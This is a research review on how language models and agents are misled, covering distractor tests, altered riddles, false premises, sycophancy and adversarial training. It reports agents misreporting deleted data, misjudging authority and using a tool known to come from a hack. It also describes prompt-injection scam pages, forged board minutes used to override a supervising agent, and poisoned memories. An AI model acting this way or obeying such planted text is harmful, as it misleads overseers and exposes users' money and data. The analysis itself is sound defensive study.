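In these experiments, researchers take questions that language models can usually answer, add or change a few ordinary, visible words, and measure how much worse the answers become. Most of the experiments don't ask the model to look for deception, so they are closer than the lie-detection studies to what happens when a model reads a misleading document while doing something else.

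### Irrelevant details

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested sixteen programs that answered questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. One paragraph mentioned that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, one program correctly answered Elway. Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the program answered Jeff Dean instead.

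Software drafted such sentences by replacing key words in the question with similar or opposite ones, adding a false answer of the right type and turning the result into a statement. Paid workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The programs' average score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%.

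People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%. However, the researchers tried up to five added sentences per question and kept the worst result, which would lower anyone's score because people sometimes make mistakes anyway. With one added sentence chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points and the programs lost about 29.

These programs treated two sentences as equivalent because their words were similar, although their meanings differed. A network fooled by an adversarial image makes the opposite mistake.

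Seven years later, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness in language models doing school mathematics. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

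Mirzadeh and colleagues called this set of problems GSM-NoOp, because the added statement requires no operation. Every model they tested did worse on it, and the weakest model's score dropped by more than 65%. Most models did no better when shown eight worked solutions to the same problem with different numbers. The researchers concluded that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

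Part of the evidence for that conclusion has since weakened. The same study had reported that models did worse when only the names and numbers in a problem changed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder.

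Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the problems with irrelevant statements, and a 65% drop is too large to be due to chance. A better objection to GSM-NoOp is that the kiwi problem is slightly ambiguous. Mathematics problems rarely include irrelevant details, so a pupil might assume that the small kiwis don't count. Jia and Liang avoided this difficulty by testing people on the same material, but Mirzadeh and colleagues tested only models.

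Newer models cope well with irrelevant facts in simple problems. According to *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), most of the larger, newer models still concluded that Tweety, a bird, flies when the researchers added an unrelated fact, such as that whales swim. Some of the best models did worse when the researchers gave them examples first.

Misleading text still lowers accuracy on harder problems. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a passage of about 37 words that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. The passage reduced accuracy from 58.7% to about 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not shrink the drop caused by the passage.

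Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be chance. But the reasoning models started with more correct answers and lost about 17% of them, while the models without a reasoning mode lost 31%. Only five models lacked a reasoning mode, and they may have been weaker for other reasons. Reasoning may therefore help somewhat, but it clearly doesn't solve the problem.

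Longer distractions can do more damage. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on 11 sets of tasks. They added an unrelated document, an unrelated chat, or a passage that resembled the question but did not help answer it.

The study reports drops in score of up to 80%, but this figure comes from the harmonic mean, a type of average that one very low score can pull down sharply. The model with the 80% drop fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on one set of tasks. With an ordinary average of the same scores, its drop is about 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, the ordinary average falls from 80 to 74 with an unrelated document and to 57 with a passage that resembles the question.

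The type of task also made a large difference. The passages that resembled the question lowered Gemini's score on one set of questions about supplied documents from 84 to 33, but lowered its score on competition mathematics only from 88 to 83. The weakness that Jia and Liang found therefore persists, mostly under different conditions. An unrelated fact in a short problem no longer misleads the best models much, but a long document that resembles the question still can.

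### Familiar questions with changed details

A text can also mislead by looking like something the model has seen many times. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 popular riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. The researchers changed the riddle so that he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so the solution no longer needs a trick.

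Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each version ten times. The researchers also gave 100 people three original and three altered riddles each.

| Average accuracy | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles, by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking for the rest. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models did better on the original version of a riddle they had memorised but worse on the altered version, which is good evidence that memory of the original caused some of the errors.

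One objection is that the models guessed sensibly, because nearly every text that looks like a riddle has a trick. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether this particular text needed one, which can fairly be called a shortcut.

The comparison with people is less fair because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants had no memorised solution to mislead them. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer "the horse" too quickly.

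The models also had their reasoning modes turned off and were asked for only a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of all the riddles right and usually recognised when there was no trick. So some new models have narrowed the gap considerably, but Claude Opus 4.6, also from 2026, had one of the largest drops.

Reasoning modes don't remove the problem completely. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a similar test in which researchers altered well-known puzzles to make them easy. Newer models did better overall, but even models with reasoning modes gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. Eleven models solved nearly all the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones.

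Models don't always favour the original answer to an altered problem. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published logic puzzles so that the original solution was still correct but no longer the only one. Three publicly downloadable models gave the original solution about as often as expected if they did not favour it. Nobody knows whether those models had seen the puzzles in training, so they may simply have had no solution to remember.

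### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied the effect of familiar sentence structures. If most questions about countries in the training data share a structure, a model might learn to respond to that structure instead of the meaning. In their example, a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?"

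To test this, they further trained three sizes of a model called OLMo 2 on 21,606 statements linking pairs of names, such as Paris and France. Each type of link had its own sentence structure. They then changed the wording, and also used the structure of one subject, such as film genres, for pairs from another, such as cities and countries. The largest model gave the expected name this often:

| Wording | Structure from the same subject | Structure from another subject |
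|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Rephrased with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The second and third rows are the most informative, because they show that the model was as likely to answer "France" when the sentence denied a link between the names as when it stated one. However, the last row shows that it often handled a different structure. It also mostly failed to respond to random words, so the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is not typical of these results.

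The losses when the researchers changed the subject are harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately used vague wording, such as saying that one thing has an established relationship with another. A sentence like that about Paris could correctly end with "France", "the Seine" or "fashion". The structure was one of the few clues to which answer the researchers wanted, so it was partly reasonable for the models to rely on it.

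Shaib and colleagues also looked for the same weakness in models they had not trained. OLMo 2's accuracy at judging the mood of a tweet fell from 85% to 48% when the instruction had a structure from a different kind of task. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed (84% to 81%). The study shows that language models can learn this shortcut, but gives little idea of how common it is in 2026 models.

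These experiments are relevant to fraud because scammers often copy the form of an honest message and change one detail. A fake invoice may be identical to last month's except for the bank account number. None of these studies tested invoices, but a model that relies on a text's familiar form could miss the changed detail.

### Questions with false premises

A false-premise question contains an untrue assumption. People can miss false premises too. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah who did.

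The best-known recent test for language models is BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions from five fields, including medicine and law. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* gives the example of asking how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. A good answer would point out that neither is likely to affect earnings.

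Three AI judges decide whether each answer clearly rejects the question's nonsensical premise, partly challenges it or accepts it, according to Steel.dev, which runs a public leaderboard. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Then newer Claude models began to reject it more than 70% of the time. Other companies' models have improved less. In May 2026, petergpt's project page, *BullshitBench v2*, reported that the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected the premise in 34 of the 100 questions and partly challenged it in another 39.

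Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports that longer reasoning often made models worse at recognising nonsense in most model families other than Anthropic's Claude. Arena suggests that this ability depends on specific training choices and doesn't simply improve as models get larger or reason longer. The large difference between companies supports that view but doesn't show which choices matter.

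The benchmark's scores also depend on how bluntly a model responds. Ashita Orbis argues in *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal blog, that the scoring doesn't separate noticing the nonsense from refusing to engage. A model that points out the problem and then tries to help may get only partial credit. A more serious weakness is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. The lie detector that accused nearly everyone had the same problem.

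*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) avoids that weakness by including sound questions. It tested a small language model that runs on the user's own device. The model invented an answer to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions and refused only 0.7% of 150 sound ones. Similar small models invented answers to false-premise questions less often, at about 26% for Google's Gemma family and about 13% for Meta's Llama family. These lower rates suggest that even small models can learn to question a premise.

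These scores don't show whether a model failed to notice the false premise or noticed it and answered anyway. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gives some evidence that models often fail to notice. It tested five models on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which had a false premise. The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for telling which questions had one.

Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound helped only a little. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.43 and 0.67. One of the better models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave sound questions an average rating of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84, so it rated most of both kinds as sound. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and larger ones may do better.

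Similar methods had separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.99) on SelfAware, an older collection. The researchers attribute most of that success to peculiarities of the collection. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise its questions, much as the pneumonia program recognised hospitals.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) argues that models miss some false premises because they check whether they have enough information to answer, but not whether the information is true. For example, a model asked for the cost of posting a parcel may notice that the weight is missing. If the text includes an unsupported weight, the model uses it. In the experiments, models adopted unsupported claims that helped to produce an answer, but not equally unsupported claims that didn't help. A scam works in a similar way when it supplies the account number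 or web address that a task requires.

Other researchers think models recognise the problem but fail to act on it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) describes a mismatch between recognising that a question has no answer and declining to answer it. Some of Wu and colleagues' agents showed a similar mismatch when they named a risk and then paid the scammer. Each explanation is probably right for some models and questions.

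Even researchers can find it hard to decide which premises are false. FalseQA, a public collection of false-premise questions, contained two copies of a question about how to light and put out a fire at the same time. One copy was labelled answerable and the other unanswerable.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, can also lead a model to accept a false premise despite evidence against it. A model can correct a user politely, so a polite answer is not necessarily sycophantic.

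Training on human approval can encourage this. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose the answer that agrees with them slightly more often than they should, the reward model learns to give agreement higher scores, and further training can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency to agree.

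A standard simplified model of this training shows how large the effect could be:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is how often people prefer the agreeing answer, and β is how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour (a smaller β allows more change). Suppose a model originally agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. If p is 60% and β is 0.2, the odds become 0.25 × 1.5⁵, or about 1.9, so the model now agrees about 65% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real answers differ in many ways besides agreement.

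Under the same formula, agreement would fall from 20% to about 3% if people preferred the correction 60% of the time. This fits the conclusion in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) that the effect depends on the bias in people's choices, so training on human approval need not increase sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies found increases in some kinds of sycophancy after such training, but that their results often could not show whether the reward model, the further training or the combination was responsible.

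Most false-premise tests can't identify sycophancy, because they present each question in only one way. To detect it, researchers need to keep the question the same and change what the user claims to believe. If the model's answer changes to match, the user's stated opinion is influencing it. If the model gives the same wrong answer regardless, the more likely cause is missing knowledge or a failure to check the premise.

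### Implied meaning and other people's beliefs

People often mean something other than what they literally say, and spotting deception can require working out what they want the listener to believe. Researchers test language models on this with tasks that psychologists designed for people. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four of them:

- In a hinting task, the model has to say what a speaker wants. For example, someone who says the room is cold may want the window closed.
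- In an irony task, the speaker means the opposite of the words.
- In a faux pas task, a character says something hurtful without realising it, and the model has to recognise both the offence and the ignorance.
- In a false-belief task, a character believes something the reader knows to be untrue. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look.

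Older models already did well on some of these. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and did better than them on irony and other non-literal language. In another study from that year, Michal Kosinski used 40 new false-belief tasks, written so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Whether GPT-4 performs at "human level" therefore depends on which tasks and which people researchers choose.

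The psychologist Tomer Ullman doubted that such success shows an understanding of other minds. In one standard task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. In 2023, Ullman made the bag transparent so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original task, often still answered that the character expected chocolate. Fascendini and colleagues later used the same method with riddles, keeping the familiar form but removing the trick.

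The review also suggests that a model trained only on text may make these errors because it has never seen a transparent bag. It might understand beliefs but fail to work out that the character can see inside. Researchers could check this by asking the model separately whether someone can see what is in a transparent bag. If it says yes and still answers "chocolate", ignorance about bags is not the cause.

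GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and in at least some studies GPT-4 closed the gap with people on the standard tasks. The dispute is now about how well that success holds up when researchers change the details of the tasks. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning makes models less sensitive to such changes.

Doing well on these tasks is also different from resisting deception. The characters in the stories are mistaken or mislead each other, but the model reads an accurate description of what happened. A scammer gives the model an inaccurate description and doesn't mention that anyone has a false belief.

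### What a wrong answer leaves open

All these experiments judge a model by its answers, but later models may have seen a published test in training, as with the hotel reviews. The kiwi problem has been public since 2024, so a 2026 model that answers 190 might have learned either to ignore irrelevant details or just the answer to that problem.

Akimitsu therefore keeps the 60 economics problems private, although this makes it harder for others to check that the added passages are irrelevant. Tests of memorisation, such as asking a model to complete a riddle, can show that the model has seen the riddle but can't rule out that it learned the solution from another version.

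The cause of an error can also be unclear when memorisation isn't an issue. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis might have learned that phrases like "but five of them" usually come before a subtraction, or it might have interpreted the question as asking only about full-sized fruit. Stating in the problem that small kiwis count would help separate these explanations, because the second could no longer explain why a model subtracted five.

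A model's explanation may not reflect the real cause of its answer, and it can be coherent even when the answer is wrong. In Akimitsu's experiment, the final answer followed from the written reasoning 85.9% of the time without the irrelevant passage and 84.6% with it. Akimitsu points out that a reviewer who checks only whether an explanation is coherent would therefore miss most of the errors.

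## Deployed agents that met scams and planted instructions

An agent that misses a changed detail on a payment page can lose its user's money, a more serious result than a language model's wrong answer to a riddle. The evidence on agents comes from live scam pages, shops with real stock, and simulated markets and towns, all of which are closer to ordinary use than riddles are.

### Two live scam sites

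In 2026, Zscaler found two live scam sites containing hidden text addressed to AI agents, and tested 26 models on both. The first site posed as software documentation and demanded $3 for a licence key that would supposedly fix an error. Zscaler gave each model a browser and a payment tool in an isolated test environment where no real money could change hands. It told each model to work independently and help developers with coding problems. Four models paid: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

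Four of the 26 models (15%) paid, but this doesn't mean that an agent has a 15% chance of paying, because Zscaler reports one outcome per model and a model can act differently when it repeats a task. Zscaler also set no spending limit, so that it could measure the greatest possible exposure. A product that asks its user to confirm each payment should do better. Some of the 22 models that didn't pay may still have missed the fraud, since an agent that answered the coding question and ignored the licence would look as safe as one that recognised the scam.

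It is also unclear how much the hidden text mattered. The site was meant to cheat human developers too, and its visible page asked them for the same payment. An agent could have paid because it obeyed the planted instructions, or because it accepted an ordinary lie about a licence fee. Showing the models the same page without the hidden text would have distinguished between these two explanations.

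For the second site, the fake copy of the cryptocurrency tracker DeBank, Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the models which sites they could trust.

| What the models saw besides the fake page | Models that judged it genuine |
|---|---|
| The real DeBank site | 0 of 26 |
| Other websites, but not the real one | 1 of 26 (GPT-5.4) |
| Nothing | 1 of 26 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

This design can separate missing information from poor judgement because the fake page stayed the same. A model that obeyed any instruction it found on a page, or couldn't tell a good site from a bad one, should have made the error even when it saw the real site. If the error disappears when the model sees the real site, the model could use the contextual cue but had lacked it.

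However, there were only two errors in 78 judgements. If the errors were random, there was a 44% chance that both would occur in the conditions without the real site. GPT-5.4's result is also odd, because it accepted the fake when shown other websites but rejected it when shown the fake alone. Missing information cannot easily explain that, but chance variation between runs might. Lacking the real site for comparison is also not enough to cause the error, since 24 models rejected the fake in every condition, though some of them may have known DeBank's real address from their training data. Missing information is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the two errors.

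### Claude as a shopkeeper

A person who talks to an agent can try one story after another, whereas a scam page is the same for every visitor. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025).

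Customers persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes and free goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

Little of this was deception. A customer who asks for a discount isn't lying, and Claudius knew who its customers were. It also refused some requests, including orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. That willingness is a different weakness from failing to spot a lie, although a liar can exploit it too.

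In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the business with better tools, including a record of what the stock had cost. The shop mostly stopped losing money. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to keep Claudius in check. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Both agents were versions of Claude, so the new one may have shared Claudius's tendency to be lenient. Claudius also believed an employee who claimed to have been elected chief executive.

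The Wall Street Journal hosted its own version of the shop and lost more money. Joanna Stern (2025) describes in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars* how reporters persuaded Claudius to give away almost everything and to buy a PlayStation 5. Once the supervising agent was in place, a reporter produced forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the supervisor's authority. The supervisor objected at first, but the goods were soon free again.

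The minutes were a plain lie, and the agent accepted them. Nothing in their wording necessarily showed that they were fake, but a human manager could have checked whether the meeting had taken place by asking anyone who had supposedly attended. Anthropic also attributed the failure partly to long conversations, which had filled the agent's context window and made it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals.

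The customers in both offices were people who enjoyed testing the agent, and some of the journalists worked hard at it. The losses are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary shop would lose. They do indicate what determined people can get out of such an agent, and an agent that deals with the public will eventually meet such people.

Agents misjudge authority outside shops too. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents with email and other tools, found that the agents repeatedly misrepresented what people intended, who was in charge and who owned what. One agent disabled its email client in a dispute over confidential information, without properly checking that the information was gone. Agents also reported deleting confidential data that was still accessible, so a user who relied on an agent's account of an incident could be misled again.

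### Sellers who manipulate a buyer's agent

In Project Vend, people manipulated an agent that was selling. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse in a simulated market, where customers' agents bought restaurant meals and home repairs from businesses' agents. The researchers had some of the businesses cheat. The milder methods were ones that people also meet, such as invented awards and false claims of popularity, while the stronger ones were planted instructions.

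The results depended heavily on the model. None of the methods changed what Claude Sonnet 4 bought. Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, except for the strongest planted instructions. Planted instructions led GPT-4o and two smaller models that anyone can download, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, to send all their payments to the cheating business. The two small models also paid it more when it used only milder, psychological methods.

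Unlike the scam sites, this market was run with and without each kind of manipulation, so the change in payments can be attributed to the manipulation. But the businesses existed only as text. An agent couldn't look up a restaurant's award or read reviews elsewhere, so the market tested how agents respond to a seller's claims more than whether they would check them. All the models named here are also more than a year old.

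The customers' agents in the study also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage for answering quickly as for offering better quality. This may matter more for deception than the manipulation itself, because many contextual cues only appear in comparison, such as a price far below other prices or a web address that differs from the real one. An agent that accepts the first offer doesn't make those comparisons, even when it would judge them well.

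### Eighty agents in eight towns

Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes an experiment from summer 2026 in which Emergence AI, a New York company that develops agents, put ten agents in each of eight simulated towns for 16 days. The towns started out identical, with the same ten characters, a town hall, a bank and access to the real daily news. Seven towns ran on one model each, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth ran on a mixture. Agents needed credits to stay active, and the simulation permanently deleted any agent that went 24 hours without any.

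The researchers left the agents alone at first and then introduced three threats:

- On day 4, the agents received phishing messages that offered free credits.
- On day 10, a false notice in the name of the town hall claimed that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI projects, including the town.
- On day 13, a tool appeared that let agents read each other's private notes. The researchers stated openly that it came from a hack.

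Techno-Science reports that none of the eight towns resisted all three threats. The third threat tested whether agents would use a tool whose origin they knew. It involved no deception, so the overall result doesn't measure gullibility alone. The town that ran on Grok can't have faced the last two threats. According to *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news report, it ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate.

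Techno-Science reports that some agents recognised the phishing messages as dangerous and warned their neighbours, but kept interacting with the messages themselves. Some agents in the study by Wu and colleagues similarly named a risk and then paid. The pattern appeared in two very different settings, a shopping errand and two weeks of life in a town, which is some evidence that it isn't specific to either.

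But "interacting" is a loose term that covers both an agent that reopens a dangerous page to examine it and one that follows the page's instructions. The episodes that Wu and colleagues counted are firmer evidence, since each ended in a payment or a submitted form. Agents in the towns also had an unusual reason to take a risk, because free credits could keep them from being deleted, whereas a shopping agent gains nothing from a fake shop.

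A warning also didn't end the danger, because some agents had saved the malicious instructions in their memory. Agents in one town reopened an address from memory about 46 hours after the attack. If researchers had checked the town just after the attack, they could have concluded it was safe.

*AgentCanary* (2026) tested this weakness by planting false or harmful content in agents' stored memories before giving the agents harmless tasks. Most of the models were vulnerable, and the study rated even GPT-5.4 as only moderately aware of the danger. Many agents appeared to trust their memories without checking them. People also trust their own notes, usually with good reason because they wrote them, but an agent's memory can contain sentences copied from a stranger's web page. Once the record of their source is lost, the agent has little evidence for checking them later.

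In every town that received the false notice from the town hall, some agents acted on it or published it before trying to verify it, although they had the day's news to check it against. They could then pass it on to others as fact. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents also accepted false information from each other and voted to "kill" a fellow agent. In such a town, an agent that does look for confirmation may find only its neighbours repeating the same claim.

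Many people would probably also have believed an official notice that came through the usual channel. The experiment had no towns with human residents, so it can't show that agents were more gullible than people. Differences between the towns are also hard to interpret because each model had only one town to itself. The ten agents in a town talked to each other all day, so their results weren't independent. An early warning from a single agent could have changed the outcome for the whole town.

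### How often agents are deceived in practice

Almost all the field evidence comes from attacks that succeeded. When agents visit a scam page and ignore it, they leave no record that anyone would publish. Some successful attacks also go unnoticed, because a user may never look into a $3 charge. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate how often agents fall for real scams, and it isn't clear whether the published cases exaggerate or understate the problem.

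The Zscaler case also shows how a test can be reported as an incident. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor, mentions financial losses, but Zscaler's agents had spent no real money. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, though none for the small amount the site requested. Those payments may well have come from other frauds. The sites were real and four models fell for one of them in a test, but there is no documented victim.

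Security companies also choose which cases to publish, and a successful attack advertises their products better than a failed one. A collection of their reports therefore can't be used to estimate a typical failure rate. The individual findings can still be true, and Zscaler did report that most models passed.

Figures for people have similar problems, but researchers have at least been able to count attempts. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten simulated phishing campaigns sent over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system in San Diego. The share who clicked the link ranged from 1.8% for an email about changing an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. Training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

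The agents in the study by Wu and colleagues completed the fraudulent payment or form in 11% to 35% of cases. That looks similar to the rate at which employees clicked, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The agents look worse than people because a payment is a much larger error than a click, and many of the employees who clicked might have stopped at the next page. The agents are partly excused because they had an errand that they could only finish by going along with the scam, while the employees had no particular reason to open the email.

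Both sets of figures vary widely. The number of employees who clicked varied seventeenfold depending on the message, and how often agents were deceived varied threefold depending on the model. A single failure rate for "people" or "AI agents" would hide most of this variation. A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same task on the same websites, with the same opportunity to look things up.

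Results for agents also go out of date quickly. The two Llama models that paid Zscaler's scammer came out in 2024, and few people would choose them for a shopping agent in autumn 2026. Newer models may resist the same page because their developers have trained them against planted instructions. But they may also have access to things the older models lacked, such as stored passwords and payment details, so a mistake could do more harm even if mistakes are rarer.

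### When one deception works on every copy

Even if agents and people made mistakes equally often, agents would be more likely to make the same ones. Two users of the same shopping agent may have agents with identical weights, whereas two employees who get the same phishing email differ in experience, mood and how closely they read.

Suppose a scam has a 5% chance of fooling each of 1,000 people, independently of the others. It will fool about 50 of them, and almost never fewer than 30 or more than 70. Now suppose that all 1,000 use the same agent, and that 5% of scam pages fool this agent every time. One page in 20 will fool all 1,000 people, and the rest will fool nobody. The average is still 50 victims per page, but a scammer who finds a page that works can use it on everyone else. A scammer who tries 14 different pages has a slightly better than even chance of finding one.

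Real agents are less uniform than that. The same model can respond differently to the same page because its output is partly random and because users word their requests differently or have different information stored in memory. But a page that succeeds half the time with every user would still be enough for a criminal.

Security researchers at Guardio got Perplexity's Comet browser to fall for a phishing page in under four minutes. The Hacker News points out that a page that works against one AI browser works on everyone who uses that browser. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the security company Varonis compromised user data by phishing an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for personal assistants.

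Using a mixture of models limits the damage, since only four of the 26 models Zscaler tested sent money to the page. Having one agent supervise another probably helps less when both run on the same model. Anthropic's shop is some evidence for this, because the supervising agent, which acted as chief executive, was lenient.

A developer can correct identical copies of an agent all at once, which is one advantage they have over people. Another security company, Zenity Labs, found two ways to attack Comet through meeting invitations, one of which could expose a user's password manager. Perplexity has since fixed both for all of Comet's users. The hospital, by contrast, had to train its employees one by one, and the training had little effect.

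## Trials of better training

An obvious remedy is to train models on the inputs that fool them, since a correction can reach every copy of a model at once. Researchers have tried this with altered images, misleading cues, board games and planted instructions. The models usually became much better at resisting what they had trained on, but their resistance to anything else varied a great deal, which matters because a deceiver can try something new.

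### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to fool it, with the correct answers attached. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation inside another:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights and L is the error. The attacker may add any change δ from a permitted set S to the image. The limit is often again 8/255 per colour value, or 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The inner part is a search for the permitted change that raises the error most, and the outer part is a search for weights that keep the error low despite that change.

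On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten categories, one training step works like this:

1. The program takes a batch of photographs and adds a small random change to each, within the limit.
2. For every colour value, it calculates whether raising or lowering the value would increase the network's error, and moves the value by 2 in that direction.
3. If a value is now more than 8 from the original, the program moves it back to the limit.
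4. It carries out steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. It gives the network the altered photographs with their original labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original and 103 after the random change, and raising it always increases the error. The value moves to 105, then 107, then 108 instead of 109, because 108 is the limit.

When Mądry and colleagues permitted large changes and trained networks with the one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, the networks learned to handle only the narrow range of changes that attack produces and had no resistance to attacks with many steps. Small networks trained against the stronger, many-step attack learned nothing useful and gave every image the same label. A robust network needs to be larger because it has to classify a photograph and all its permitted variations correctly, which requires a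 more complicated boundary between categories.

The inner search isn't guaranteed to find the worst permitted change, so a low error doesn't guarantee that almost no permitted change could fool the network on those images. But when Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, it kept ending at nearly the same error, so changes that are much worse are probably hard to find by this method.

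Later tests support them. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under their strongest direct attack, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a standard set of four attacks, lists their method at 44.04%. Other defences held up less well. One network on the leaderboard scored 71.28% on the standard attacks but 64.20% after testers added images made to fool the network it had started from.

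In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network was one that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The newest entries on the list also date from 2024, so better networks may exist elsewhere. These are RobustBench's figures for changes of up to 8/255, including those for CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 categories:

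| Network | Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
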